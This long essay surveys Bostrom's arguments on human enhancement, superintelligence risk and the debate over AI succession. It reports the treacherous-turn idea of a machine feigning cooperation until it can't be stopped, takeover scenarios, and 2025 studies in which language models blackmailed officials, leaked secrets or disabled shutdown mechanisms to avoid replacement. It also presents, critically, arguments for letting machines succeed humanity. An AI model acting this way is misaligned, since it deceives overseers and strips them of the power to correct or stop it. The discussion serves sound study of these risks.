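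Intelligence is the main example. Critics have worried that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete harder or invent deadlier weapons, even if enhancement were medically safe. Very few of these critics would want to make people duller. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, doubted that a general improvement would benefit anyone, because people would lose their advantage once everybody shared it. He asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. If intelligence only helped people get ahead of others, making everyone equally duller would do no harm. But it would, because people also use intelligence to cure diseases and understand the world.

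A critic can pass the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because people would have to change their clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. They also say the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children's traits than they have now.

Inequality is a harder case for Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. If only the rich could afford to become cleverer, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be better for the rich to suffer slight brain damage. Few people would say yes, but a critic could answer that brain damage would hurt the rich without helping anyone else, while a further advantage could give them power over everyone else. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is limited here, because moving a person of average welfare up or down makes society less equal, which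 gives someone who cares about equality a good reason to defend the present level.

### The poisoned water supply

A change can also be too expensive to make even when the result would be better, which may be why the United States has not adopted the metric system. To deal with such costs, Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test. They imagine a poison in the water supply that nobody can remove and that will cause mild brain damage throughout the population. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and almost anyone would want people to use it.

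Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody prevents it. Bostrom and Ord say it would be absurd to put more poison in the water to keep people as they are. But a society that lets intelligence rise ends up where it would have been if it had used the therapy without any poison. They argue that if the result is good in one case, it is good in the other.

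The poison example rebuts most objections based on transition costs. A cleverer population might want new school curricula, more complicated tax rules and harder games, but people would face the same adjustments when the poison faded, and nobody would keep drinking it to avoid them.

The objection about risk is harder to answer. Bostrom and Ord say that anyone who decides what to do about the fading poison has already taken the risks into account. That is true of the social effects of higher intelligence, which nobody in the story has yet seen. But the whole population has lived with the gene therapy for many years, so doctors know much more about its side effects than they could have before anyone used it. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming the treatment is medically safe, which the developers of a real treatment would have to prove.

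They add that uncertainty includes good surprises. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, had debated whether to acquire modern intelligence, it could not have foreseen literature, music or nuclear weapons. Such a decision would be hard to assess in advance, though few people would now wish that the tribe had refused.

Another objection draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value, the view that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who agrees with Cohen can oppose both raising and lowering intelligence without claiming that the present level is best, so the Reversal Test doesn't show that they are biased. The poisoned water case is harder for them, because they would have some reason to preserve the level people had grown used to, though surely not enough to justify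 poisoning anyone. Cohen's view gives a better reason to protect particular things that enhancement might destroy, such as a friendship or a way of life, than to protect an average level of intelligence.

People who think acting is morally different from allowing something to happen can also resist the argument. They can let the poison fade and still refuse to start an enhancement programme. Bostrom and Ord do not rule this out, because they discuss only consequences.

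Both tests are more useful for small changes than for large ones. Bostrom and Ord admit that the tests give less definite results when the change is very large, because the best level might then lie somewhere between the starting level and the proposed one. They also imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by gene therapy and recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than they are today, and ask at which point anyone should have stopped. The question is fair, but a series of changes can be attractive at every step and still lead to a result people would have refused at the start. Joy worried that people would hand their decisions to machines through just such a series of steps.

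### Why evolution has not done it already

A critic might object to the Reversal Test that natural selection has already found the best level. Bostrom takes this seriously, because medicine often fails even when doctors are only trying to repair the body. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue that anyone proposing an enhancement should explain why, if the change is so good, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of explanation.

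The conditions that limited human brain size may have changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a treatment that slightly increased brain growth might be worth having today even though it would have been harmful on the savannah. The gain could be modest, however. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in ability between people.

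People may also want things that evolution does not favour. Natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whereas people want to be happy and to make their own choices. Contraception is the clearest example. It lets people control whether they have children. They did not evolve a natural ability to turn off their fertility at will because people with that ability would have tended to have fewer children.

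Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a dangerous form of anaemia. Where malaria is common, everyone would ideally have exactly one copy, but inheritance makes this impossible. When both parents have one copy, each child has a 25 percent chance of getting two. Parents could use genetic screening to ensure that a child had exactly one.

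The question also gives reason to doubt some popular enhancements. Stimulants such as modafinil keep people awake, but sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't understand its other functions well. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore advise more caution about reducing sleep than about increasing the calories the brain burns.

A good answer removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that a treatment will work. Evolutionary explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that our appetite for rich food suits a world of scarcity, so people might benefit from reducing it. They admitted that earlier attempts had limited success. Drugs such as semaglutide have since reduced appetite much more successfully, which fits their suggestion.

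Most of their best examples are modest adjustments, and none would make anyone posthuman. To gain capacities far beyond the human range, people would probably need things that evolution could not make. Bostrom and colleagues mention a design for artificial red blood cells that would let a person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. It is clear why such cells did not evolve, but nobody has built them.

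### Whether posthumans could have dignity

*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a collection that Bostrom edited with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, calls opponents of radical enhancement "bioconservatives". Many of them object that radical enhancement would undermine human dignity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers that "dignity" has two meanings. It can be a moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, or a quality, the worthiness or nobility that some people have more of than others. A torturer, for example, has as much dignity as anyone in the first sense but very little in the second.

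The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that people will stop believing in equal dignity if they stop believing that only humans have it. Bostrom replies that giving moral status to one group doesn't take it away from another. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and did not take it from those who already had it.

This precedent is encouraging but imperfect. The excluded groups had the same basic capacities as the people who excluded them, so including them gave nobody grounds to claim a higher status. Posthumans would have greater capacities and might claim to count for more. Bostrom makes this worry harder to dismiss by saying that dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on our origins. To answer it, he needs to hold that everyone above some threshold has equal status, however far above it they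 are. Most people already believe something like this, since they don't think clever people deserve more rights.

The bioethicist Leon Kass raises a different fear, about dignity as a personal quality. He expects technical mastery of human nature to leave people like the contented, shallow citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that those citizens are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their intelligence and feelings. He concludes that people should protect individual choice against governments that want to design their citizens.

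Other critics, including George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, warned that posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary humans, who might strike first to protect themselves. Bostrom thinks enhancement is more likely to produce a continuous range of differently modified people than two hostile species. He adds that the tallest 90 percent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent, but laws and institutions hold society together. Height gives people little power over one another, though, so the comparison is reassuring only about modest enhancements. Bostrom treats a being that could take over the planet as a separate case, and says its creator would have to ensure it was humane.

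He is also sceptical of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's worry that children would feel less free if they knew their parents had chosen their genes. In the 1970s, people wrongly predicted that children conceived through in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological harm. But those parents had not chosen their children's talents, so the precedent does not fully answer Habermas's worry.

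### Ageing and the duty to enhance

Bostrom is especially critical of people who accept ageing. *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) represents ageing as a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. Since nobody can defeat it, people organise an efficient supply of victims, and wise men explain that being eaten is part of the natural order. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king realises how many people would have lived if the work had started sooner. Bostrom's point is that people may have accepted ageing only because they had no choice.

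In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, listed problems that much longer lives might cause. The Council then said it did not consider the present average lifespan ideal, but would not want to shorten it. Bostrom and Ord find this puzzling, and complain that the Council dropped the subject without explaining why a longer life would be worse if a shorter one would be too.

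The fable is a less convincing guide to the consequences of ending ageing. Killing the dragon changes little except that people stop being eaten, whereas ending ageing would affect population, inheritance and how long powerful people kept their positions. It might also change how people develop. In *What is transhumanism*, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have achieved if they were still alive and healthy, but concedes that they might have become rigid old grumps. Society should prepare for these effects, but they seem a weak reason to let people die of a condition that doctors could treat.

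Some philosophers go further than Bostrom, who argues mainly that people should be free to enhance themselves and could benefit from it. Savulescu claimed in 2001 that parents have a moral obligation to select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He held that this obligation applies even if society gains nothing. He would let others try to persuade parents to make that choice, but not force them to.

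Choosing one embryo over another doesn't improve any child's life, because it brings a different child into existence. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom and Ord say that hardly anyone thinks parents may deliberately select an embryo with a disorder that causes severe intellectual disability. They ask why, if there is reason not to choose lower intelligence, there would be no reason to choose higher. A critic can answer that avoiding a serious disadvantage matters more than gaining an extra advantage. Parents would also need a way to decide which life was best, though a calm child and an ambitious one might both have good lives.

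The bioethicist John Harris defends a duty to enhance in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007). In his view, the moral case for a treatment depends on how much good it does, whether it cures a disease or improves on normal health. His most useful example is vaccination, which gives healthy people a resistance to disease they would otherwise lack. If parents should vaccinate their children, they can't object to an enhancement merely because the child is already healthy. But vaccination prevents serious harm and often protects other people. A duty based on those reasons might extend to a treatment that prevented dementia, but it would not require parents to give a child perfect pitch.

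## Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence and competition

Nick Bostrom never assumed that good posthuman lives would come about by themselves. In 1998, the year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, he told an online mailing list that a sudden technological leap might lead to any of several futures, and that choices people made beforehand might determine which one. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* sorts the possibilities into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. He argues for enhancement by describing how good posthuman lives could be, but warns that people might lose the chance of them, either because competition strips minds of everything worth having or because a machine with the wrong goal takes control.

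### What competition might do to minds

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues against the belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life. Natural selection gave humans a love of music and jokes only because those tastes, or something connected with them, helped their ancestors reproduce. If conditions change, selection may remove traits it once favoured.

Biological evolution is too slow to make this urgent. Bostrom is more worried about uploads, which could copy themselves quickly and edit their own abilities. An upload that earned slightly more than its rivals could afford to run more copies of itself, so small differences in efficiency would soon determine which minds filled the world.

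In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads gradually outsource their own thinking. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping its own skill at arithmetic. Later it rents a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to examine its goals and make its decisions. Each rental saves money, and uploads that keep their old abilities out of sentiment fall behind. In the end the economy consists of specialised modules trading with one another, and Bostrom supposes that none of them, alone or in combination, is conscious.

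Bostrom returned to this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagines a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but containing no one whose welfare matters. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. The image is disturbing because an economist measuring output would consider this society a success.

In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, friendship, sport and art take time, and a mind that gave them up could produce more. Bostrom considers one reason play might survive. People may have evolved to be witty or musical partly because such talents, like a peacock's tail, are hard to fake, and so they advertise a healthy brain. Competition would then reward some play. But he expects advanced minds to find more efficient ways of proving their abilities, such as letting an inspector test them or read their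 code, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches as proof of wealth.

Bostrom says both scenarios are possible but does not claim that either is likely. They show that a world could grow steadily more productive and more intelligent while everything people care about disappeared, without anyone intending it.

One objection to the outsourcing scenario is that consciousness must be useful, since evolution produced and kept it. If it helps a mind combine information from many sources, for example, an efficient mind would not give it up. This argument is reasonable for animals but much weaker for a network of rented modules, because evolution had to work with neurons and could not redesign the brain from scratch. Consciousness might be the best way for a brain to do something that software could do more efficiently without it. Neither side can develop its case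 much further until someone explains what consciousness does.

*Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, considers whether uploads would enjoy working all the time. Employers might select people who like work, and uploads would be free of injury, but nobody knows whether happy minds would work harder. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful, saying in the same discussion that uploads might earn very little but need not suffer pain, hunger or cold, and could live in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another participant, Sebastian Hagen, answers that uploads who cared about such comforts would lose out to uploads who cared only about their jobs. Hanson replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

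Hanson also points out that foragers despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life. He asks people to study how their descendants experience their lives before disowning them. That is good advice about hard-working uploads, who might be proud of what they do, but it doesn't help with unconscious modules, which experience nothing.

### Who could steer evolution

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. An authority could tax minds that had given up everything but work, subsidise those that kept the capacities people value, or prevent anyone from creating the most ruthless kinds. But if one country did this alone, its citizens would be outcompeted by unregulated rivals elsewhere. Independent colonies in space would create the same problem. He concludes that if competition does favour minds that do nothing but work, only a singleton could stop the trend.

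In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could even be a moral code, if everyone followed it and gave preferential treatment to others who did.

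Bostrom's argument for a singleton has a gap, because a way of life can lose its share of the world's wealth without dying out. If property rights were secure, a community that enjoyed its leisure might live well for a very long time beside richer neighbours who never rested. It would disappear only if those neighbours could take its property or price it out of the market, as Moravec expected robots to do to people. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that only a singleton could guarantee protection against both.

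Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton also makes his conclusion less striking. If a shared code that people enforce on one another counts as a singleton, then saying that only a singleton could solve a worldwide coordination problem is close to saying that only worldwide coordination could. A treaty that every power obeyed might be enough, without a world government.

Bostrom sees other advantages in a singleton. It could end arms races and stop a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources everybody was competing for, according to a model by Hanson. It might also prevent one group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's wealth.

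The main danger is that a singleton might turn out badly. When a state ruins its economy today, people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and people would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable. Some of the technologies that would help create a singleton could therefore also make a bad one impossible to remove.

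Even so, he thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He cites the long growth of human organisation from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. The recent trend is less clear than he suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up, so the world gained international institutions and independent governments at the same time.

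The proposal also fits awkwardly with his defence of enhancement, in which he wanted to protect individual choice from governments, because it would let a worldwide authority influence which kinds of mind prosper. He can answer that a singleton could resemble a liberal state, with elected leaders and citizens who pursue their own goals, and that it might only enforce a few background rules. Competition can also take away choices, since a person who must give up music to earn a living has not freely chosen to. But a rule against making certain kinds of mind still limits what people may become, and somebody has to decide which kinds are worth protecting.

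### Why a clever machine might have a worthless goal

A machine could also become a singleton before anyone had agreed to have one. This is the main danger described in *Superintelligence*, and the book's argument for it begins with two claims from an earlier paper.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful for any goal, so a superintelligent machine might have no final goal except to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on an island. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably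 not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without recognising what is good or acting on it, which many people find hard to believe. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and use that skill to move all his suffering to Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty people use to understand morality and still be better than people at achieving its goals.

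The thesis is convincing as a claim about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Neither he nor Bostrom shows that engineers are likely to build one. Bostrom says that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human values, but this seemed more obvious in 2012 than it does now. Language models trained on vast amounts of human writing can describe human values in detail. A model that can describe a value may still not pursue it, so the problem remains in a different form.

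Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue similar intermediate ones. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist and still has that goal later. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would also help with almost any goal. Even a machine designed only to count grains of sand could have reasons to act against people, because they might switch it off and they use land and energy that it could use for counting.

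Bostrom describes several exceptions to the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advice might not need to become cleverer itself. Another might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or accept destruction if it expected its replacement to pursue the same end. Competition with equally powerful agents would complicate matters further, in ways he says we do not fully understand.

Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could use more and more resources after making them, checking that it had counted correctly. This happens only if further checking doesn't conflict with the machine's other goals. The example is a good warning against careless design, but it doesn't prove that every modest goal leads to unlimited expansion.

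Testing might not reveal that a machine has a dangerous goal. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, find it cooperative, and release it. But a weak system with a bad goal would have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

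The turn can happen without a long-standing plot. Suppose a machine's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor might object, it doesn't reveal this until he can't stop it.

This argument makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety than it appears. It can also make the theory hard to test, since a safe machine and a dangerous one waiting to act would behave alike. But a machine would have to get better at deception before it could fool everyone, and researchers might catch its early, clumsy attempts.

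### Whether one system could take over

A machine would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage to take over, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He thinks the first superintelligence might get one because it could improve very quickly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, also expect the shift from human to machine control to be sudden. By the time programmers found the right software, there might already be enough computers to run many copies of it, and the copies could work on improving themselves, as I. J. Good had suggested.

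The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's basic fear as an evolutionary fear that a smarter competitor will outmatch humanity. He compares people with gorillas, which are also primates but now depend on us for their survival. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he thinks people owe their position to a slightly wider set of mental abilities than other animals have.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this in a review of the book, criticizing Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit and that brings power as it grows. Long before humans appeared, evolution had produced much larger and more complex brains without giving the animals that had them control of anything. Elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

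Bostrom can reply that his definition requires only skill at planning and prediction, and that a machine could be dangerous while remaining bad at many other things. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system must match every human talent before it can do harm, but a weaker defense of the expectation of a sudden takeover. If intelligence consists of many abilities, a machine might improve rapidly at programming but slowly at persuasion or running a factory, and its weakest necessary skill could hold it back for years.

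Others doubted that intelligence would be enough even if it grew quickly. Commenters on a post by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, discussed a team with a budget of a billion dollars, which by one estimate would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Diego Caleiro thought this estimate was too high, because a project would not need half of the world economy if it gained a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal wealth faster than the world economy grew. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output (about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time), and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought that governments were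 more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

Other readers brought up Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered a large empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics pointed out that both had many local allies and that European diseases were killing their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, thought the point about allies supported Bostrom, since a machine could also find allies. It might advise one side in a human war and be in charge by the end.

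The conquests show that a small force can defeat enormous numbers when its enemies are divided, but the Spaniards also had steel, horses and immunity to smallpox, so the conquests don't show that intelligence alone is enough. Christiano agreed that a very fast change in abilities could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. But he thought such a change was unlikely and that better communication could make it even less likely.

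In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo later argued that even gradual progress might be enough to give one group such an advantage. He acknowledged that no single country gained one in the Industrial Revolution, because several advanced nations kept one another in check. That precedent counts against a single winner, but people outside the leading nations still lost a great deal of power to them.

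If several powerful systems emerged instead, people would return to the competition that worried Bostrom in 2004. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument against the all-or-nothing view that AI would solve every other problem if people gave it the right goals. Even if each machine did what its owner asked, rivalry between the owners could still lead to results that none of them wanted.

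### Misbehaviour in tests

Researchers can now test some of the claims in *Superintelligence* about intermediate goals on working systems. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) placed 16 language models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them ordinary business goals and let them send emails without approval. The company then planned either to replace the model or to change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed an official or leaked confidential information. One model did so much less often when its written reasoning described the situation as a test, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

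The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in normal use. In a plainer test, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

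Both experiments fit Bostrom's prediction that a system will resist replacement or shutdown because either would stop it from reaching its goal. But the models also learned from many human stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and they may have been repeating those. A model repeating such a story could still do damage, though there would be less reason to expect it to gather resources or hide its intentions whenever that would serve its goal, which Bostrom's theory also predicts.

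## The view that machines should succeed us

Bostrom worries that people might lose the future to machines by mistake, whereas successionists are willing to hand it over. They mostly imagine people giving up the leading role, as ageing parents do, though some say they would also accept human extinction.

### Machines as children

The comparison with parents comes from Hans Moravec, whose forecast about robots and prices had alarmed Joy. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes intelligent machines as our artificial progeny and expects the boundary between biological and "postbiological" intelligence to dissolve. Jan Kulveit's critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes Moravec as saying that the prospect alarms him less than it does many people because he considers the machines "ourselves in more potent form".

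Parents can usually rely on some affection from their children because evolution gave both sides reasons to care, but machines would have no such history. In an exchange reported in Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, Michael Anissimov objects that many possible minds would not care about us even if we welcomed them into our society. Engineers might build machines that did care, but then people's safety would depend on good engineering, and calling the machines our children would not make people any safer.

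The economist Robin Hanson uses the same comparison to argue against control. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he complains that people who fear AI will accept only machines that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He sees no reason in long-term trends or basic theory to expect AIs to kill everyone soon.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most eminent scientist to defend succession. He helped found modern reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025. His talk "AI Succession" drew attention in 2023. Jack Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 340* that Sutton argued people will create machines that surpass them and then take over as the main drivers of progress. Sutton thought humanity could arrange a "comfortable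 retirement" if it managed the transition carefully.

Sutton explained his reasoning more fully in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He has four premises:

1. No government or organisation dominates humanity or gives it a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
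4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed us. Because this counts augmented humans as successors, many transhumanists could accept it without wanting machines to replace anybody.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, because a world authority could forbid superintelligence even after researchers knew how to build it. No such authority exists today, but Bostrom thinks one is more likely than not to emerge. The last premise is also less certain than Sutton makes it sound, since Ernest Davis doubts that power grows with intelligence. Sutton's argument requires machines to become so much more intelligent than people that wealth, votes and armies no longer matter.

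Patel accepts all four steps but doesn't find them comforting. Sutton gives him reasons to be positive. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things replicate without understanding how they work, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds, by contrast, would understand how they work and could improve themselves deliberately.

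Sutton's idea of designed minds doesn't describe today's AI very well. Engineers train large language models on huge amounts of data and still understand only part of what happens inside them, so in that respect the models are more like children.

Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that even if we see AIs as kin, we could be right to worry about giving them power, just as people would be right to worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, who were also human. Sutton says he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answers that Russians who were tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering.

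Patel and Sutton come closest to agreement on how to bring up AIs. Patel suggests giving AIs sound values without planning their lives, as parents do with children. Sutton asks whether any universal values exist. Patel doubts it, but says that parents can teach honesty without settling what true morality is. This seems right, and it gives people a reason to keep trying to influence machines even if Sutton is correct that machines will one day surpass them.

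### Faggella's worthy successor

In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella describes a machine intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value.

Faggella explained the idea in September 2025 at a symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people should insist on remaining the torch if AI could carry the flame much further.

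These conditions make Faggella harder to satisfy than Sutton. By his standard, it would be a disaster if a race between companies produced a powerful but unfeeling machine. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the astronomer Martin Rees sets a similar condition in an episode whose title includes the words "If they're conscious we should step aside".

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, sets no such condition. He argues from thermodynamics that futures in which matter captures more free energy are more likely, and he wants people to speed this up. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But if thermodynamics already makes this outcome more likely, it is not clear why people need to help. A tendency in nature also isn't a reason to assist it, just as gravity's pull on buildings doesn't give engineers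 a reason to help them fall.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

Successionists often run together three claims: that succession is inevitable, that it is permissible and that it is good.

The claim that machines will inevitably succeed us is a forecast that people will build machines more capable than themselves, that nobody will be able to prevent this, and that those machines will gain power. The forecast could come true even if the machines were not conscious, and a person can believe it and still dread the outcome.

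Anyone who claims that succession is permissible has to explain why it would not wrong the people now alive. Their consent might be part of the explanation, along with the comfortable retirement Sutton describes for them. The claim that succession is permissible doesn't strictly require conscious machines either. If every couple freely decided not to have children, many people would think they had acted within their rights, whatever came afterwards.

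The claim that succession would be good requires the most assumptions. The successors' existence must have value, which on most accounts means they must be conscious. That value must not depend on being human, and it must outweigh what would be lost with us. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings.

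Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a much weaker position. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent human extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity, they think a successor that could preserve and pass on that value might be useful. Someone who rejects Shiller's conclusion can accept this one, because it does not call for humanity to die out early to make way for a successor.

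Critics object that inevitability doesn't make an outcome good. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that is no reason to welcome it. Sutton agrees that succession could turn out well or badly, but he thinks people who accept it will face it more sensibly. However, engineers who believe they can't prevent succession may stop trying, which would make it more likely.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

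The successors might have no experience at all, like the minds in Bostrom's Disneyland without children.

Successionists reply that silicon and biology are only different materials, so a digital mind could be as conscious as a human one. Many philosophers agree, but even if they are right, any particular machine might still lack consciousness. The machines most likely to seize power may also lack the qualities that Faggella wants, since there is little reason to expect them in a tool that relentlessly pursues a badly chosen goal.

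Asking a machine whether it is conscious won't help much, because language models learn from text by conscious people and can describe feelings whether or not they have any. Kulveit adds that people's interests bias the answers in both directions. Developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win protection and resources from users.

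A successionist can reasonably answer that people should wait for a reliable test of machine consciousness, but this gives up any argument for haste. Faggella might say that delay also does harm if digital minds would have lives of unimaginable bliss. But successors who could last for millions of years would lose little if people spent another century making sure such minds could feel it.

If machines became conscious, it would be harder to justify controlling them. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) argues that imposing our values on machines with minds of their own would amount to slavery. Sutton similarly asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. His question appears in a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length.

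Most parents would not, but society does restrain dangerous adults, and the police can arrest a grown-up child for murder. A conscious machine might be entitled to decent treatment, but that would not entitle it to rule. People could also avoid the problem by not building conscious machines until they knew how to live with them.

### Consent

Kulveit's main moral objection is that most people want their own children to inherit the future. He concludes that anyone who wants to replace humanity would have to rely mainly on force or trickery, and that neither would make the replacement right.

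Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. He also said that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or national governments, and he warned against feeling entitled to a good future just because humans were here first. Most people do have little power over world events, but that is usually a reason to give them more, and it can't justify taking away what they have.

Succession could conceivably be voluntary. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* imagines people admiring their AI companions as compassionate and poetic. If people also came to prefer such companions to having children, humanity might dwindle without coercion. Kulveit warns that persuasive machines could manipulate people into this. Some users already depend emotionally on chatbots and campaign for the chatbots' rights, and he expects later systems to be more persuasive but not necessarily wiser.

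Even without manipulation, some people would refuse and go on having children. A strictly voluntary succession would leave them alone, so Sutton's succession probably cannot be both voluntary and complete.

### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means favouring members of one's own species merely because they belong to it. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word popular in the 1970s by comparing the mistreatment of animals to racism. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting digital minds to take over.

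The account of their argument is second-hand and comes from *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, who says Page argued passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Samuel dates the accusation to 2015, while Price dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.

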